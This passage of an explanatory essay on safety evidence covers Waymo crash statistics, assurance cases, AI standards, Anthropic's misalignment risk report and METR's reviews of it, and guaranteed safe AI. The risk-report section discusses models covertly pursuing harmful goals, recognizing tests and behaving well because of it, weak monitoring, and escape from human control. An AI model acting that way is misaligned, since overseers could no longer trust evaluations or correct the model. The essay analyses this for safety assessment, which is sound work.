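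Nobody can yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death, or about 525 million if two people died. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The national rate is also only a rough standard for cars that drive mainly in cities.

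This is strong evidence that a system full of learned components can be safer than human drivers, and nobody had to prove a bound on any network to get it. But it came only after the cars were carrying passengers. It also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the current one. Crash counts leave out other kinds of harm, such as the delay Waymo's cars caused to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

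No comparable result exists for other companies. IIHS counted 50 crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but US rules do not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

### Joining unlike evidence

A new car has no record on the road, so its developers have to combine whatever evidence they can get. They do this in an assurance case, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case for the braking car with a monitor might divide its main claim as follows:

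| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The fallback stops the car from every recoverable state | Proof from the equations of motion |
| The radar never reads more than 1 m too high | Measurements on a test range |
| The monitor keeps running if the network's computer fails | Design review, and tests in which engineers switch that computer off |
| The road is dry and the speed at most 20 m/s | Checks by other sensors during the drive |
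| The engineers have overlooked no serious hazard | Hazard analysis, falsification and, later, field data |

No formula combines these items. ScenicProver can calculate a bound because each piece of its evidence is a probability over the same set of runs. The claim that the engineers have overlooked nothing has no such probability, so a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough.

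Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows and inspects pipes. Its developers broke the mission into goals and drew a diagram linking each goal to its evidence. They verified the networks that interpret the sonar, verified some properties of the closed loop, and added monitors for the rest. This is about as complete as assurance arguments get for research vehicles, yet Farrell and colleagues still conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

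An assurance case can also go wrong because its writers set out to show that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The Nimrod had no learned components, but a developer whose self-driving cars have an impressive record could easily make the same mistake.

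### What current standards ask for

Standards for learned components mostly require an argument of this kind and leave the developer to supply the evidence. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, dates from 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case that covers the whole product, including its machine learning, and lists topics the case must address. It does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. The developer must also track indicators of safety in use and revise the case when they contradict it.

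In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It adapts existing car-safety standards to learned components and gives guidance on deriving their safety requirements from those of the vehicle, choosing and checking training data, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less formal agreement than a full standard. ISO must review ISO/PAS 8800 after three years and can keep it as a PAS for at most six.

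The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes a more detailed approach, which it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data cover them, document the training, and estimate how well the network's performance will carry over to new inputs. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work and took comments until February 2026.

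These documents make omissions harder to hide and require developers to connect a network's requirements to those of the vehicle or aircraft. But a developer could follow every recommended step for the distance network and still not know whether its worst overestimate on the road is 3 m or 50 m.

### A risk report for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to write similar arguments, but they have far less to measure. The catastrophes these arguments address have never happened, so there are no incidents to count and no human rate to compare with.

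Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to support its conclusion about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. One is that the company's models probably can't do much harm covertly. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Others concern how likely safeguards are to prevent harm from a misaligned model.

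The "very unlikely" claim rests on four weaker claims, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. As with redundant sensors, these together support a strong conclusion only if they do not share a cause of error.

A possible shared cause is that models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that this may happen more often than it believes. The problem goes beyond the accidental differences between a driving simulator and real roads, because a model might behave well in response to recognizing the test.

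*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave little credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that were withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

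The review was fairly brief and relied on the risk report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither.

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to consider a system safe. A car that cannot exceed walking pace is fairly safe whatever its network does. But this reason no longer applies once the developer builds something more capable, and if the safeguards and alignment training are not enough to establish safety by then, the developer has no safety argument left. There are signs that this may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

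A conclusion can be right even if the published argument for it is weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier edition from February, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not usually make standardized claims that outsiders can "cleanly" verify or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step toward this, but a reviewer cannot refute "somewhat unlikely" the way they could refute a claimed crash rate by counting accidents.

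### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace such judgments with proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 co-authors include Seshia and Wing. Their proposal has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
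- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This is Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P on a much larger scale, with the world model in place of the environment E. The proof may establish a bound on a probability, such as a chance of collision below one in a billion per hour. The AI system can be arbitrarily complicated, since the verifier may only have to check each plan the system proposes, much as a Simplex monitor checks commands.

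Most objections concern the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols and extends to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, an adequate description would have to include a great deal of biology that nobody can model. A simple bound shows how much depends on this:

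P(harm) ≤ P(harm occurs and the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

A verifier may prove that the probability of failure in its model is below one in a billion per hour. But if the model leaves out something important in one hour in a million, the guarantee for the real world is about a thousand times weaker. Nobody can prove how often the model is wrong, because that is an empirical question.

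Supporters reply that the model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will, and that it can be cautious where knowledge is poor. This is fair, and engineers already work this way when they assume the worst grip a tyre may have. But caution has drawbacks, as it did for the monitor that had to allow for every pedestrian who might step out.

By 2026 the three parts had advanced unevenly. Writing proofs, once the most laborious part, had become much easier, as in ScenicProver's drone study. World models had improved far less, and the proofs in that study hold only for a simulated drone. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed to try the approach in limited domains such as energy networks, where engineers already have good models. No developer has published a guarantee of this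 kind for general-purpose models that can take almost any action.
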